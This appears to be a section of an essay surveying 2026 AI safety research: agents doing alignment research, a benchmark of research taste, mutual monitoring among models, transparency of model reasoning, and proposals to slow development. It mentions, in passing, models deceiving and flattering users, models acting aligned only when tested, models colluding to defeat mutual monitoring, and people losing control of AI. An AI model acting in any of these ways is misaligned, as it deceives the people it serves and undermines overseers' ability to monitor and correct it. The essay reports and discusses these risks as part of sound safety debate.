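Most recently, researchers have used models' fluency to have them do safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Working on one problem at a time, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the scores and tried again. For privacy violations, the agent worked with three public tests, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

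The researchers scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a fix that raises a model's good behavior from 60% of cases to 90% scores 75%. The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems without much loss of ability. The methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is modest but direct evidence of transfer.

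Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from didn't help. Part of the agents' advantage may be that they could try so many methods, but people can use that advantage too, wherever tests can separate good methods from bad ones.

Choosing what to research is a different skill. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best result is hard to distinguish from luck. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The results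 show no sign of the rapid improvement models have made in programming, though the differences are too small to show that models are getting worse.

AI helps most with the parts of research where success is easy to measure, which include much of the work of making AI more capable. Safety researchers will fall behind unless they find measures of their own. *Alignment is not solved* suggests some ways around models' poor research taste, such as letting them try many ideas and repeatedly replicate the interesting results. Replication would catch flukes, but an idea that answers the wrong question can also replicate.

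Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) warns against waiting for AI to finish the safety work, because companies will keep giving it more dangerous tasks in the meantime. Its view of supervision is more optimistic: models have kept getting better aligned even after people could no longer check everything, because models can monitor each other, which works as long as they don't collude.

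### What to do with the time

The case for early fluency is a reason to study current models intensively, but not everyone who accepts it does so. One researcher told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. That may work for mistakes people notice, but they still need to look for the others. Hubinger's list is more useful. He wants model organisms trained on long projects, and tools that read a model's internal representations during training. He argues that a more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test, but it won't necessarily get better at not thinking about the act.

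Anyone who mainly fears that models will stop reasoning in words has a more urgent task, because a design decision at one company could make years of monitoring work obsolete. 凤凰网 reports that Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who work on safety at DeepMind, called the fall in Astra's transparency worrying. They think developers can plan for transparency at the design stage and still make models more capable, but that competition weakens the incentive to do so and regulation might have to restore it.

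If Steven Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, both of these programmes mostly prepare researchers for the wrong kind of AI. They would do better to work out how to give an AI good motives when it hasn't learned them by imitation, and to practise on systems like AlphaZero. This work would deserve some effort even if there were only a 20% chance that he is right.

Slowing AI development would give all of these projects more time. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the release of the most advanced models without halting research, and Legg called the proposal worth considering. It might not lengthen the study period much, since companies would keep using their unreleased models to build better ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* doubts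 that a pause is feasible, or that governments would use the time well.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Waiting has some merit, because a year spent studying models that can nearly automate AI research would probably teach people more than a year spent studying today's models. But people would have to recognise when models had reached that point, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they would need to track are getting harder to measure.
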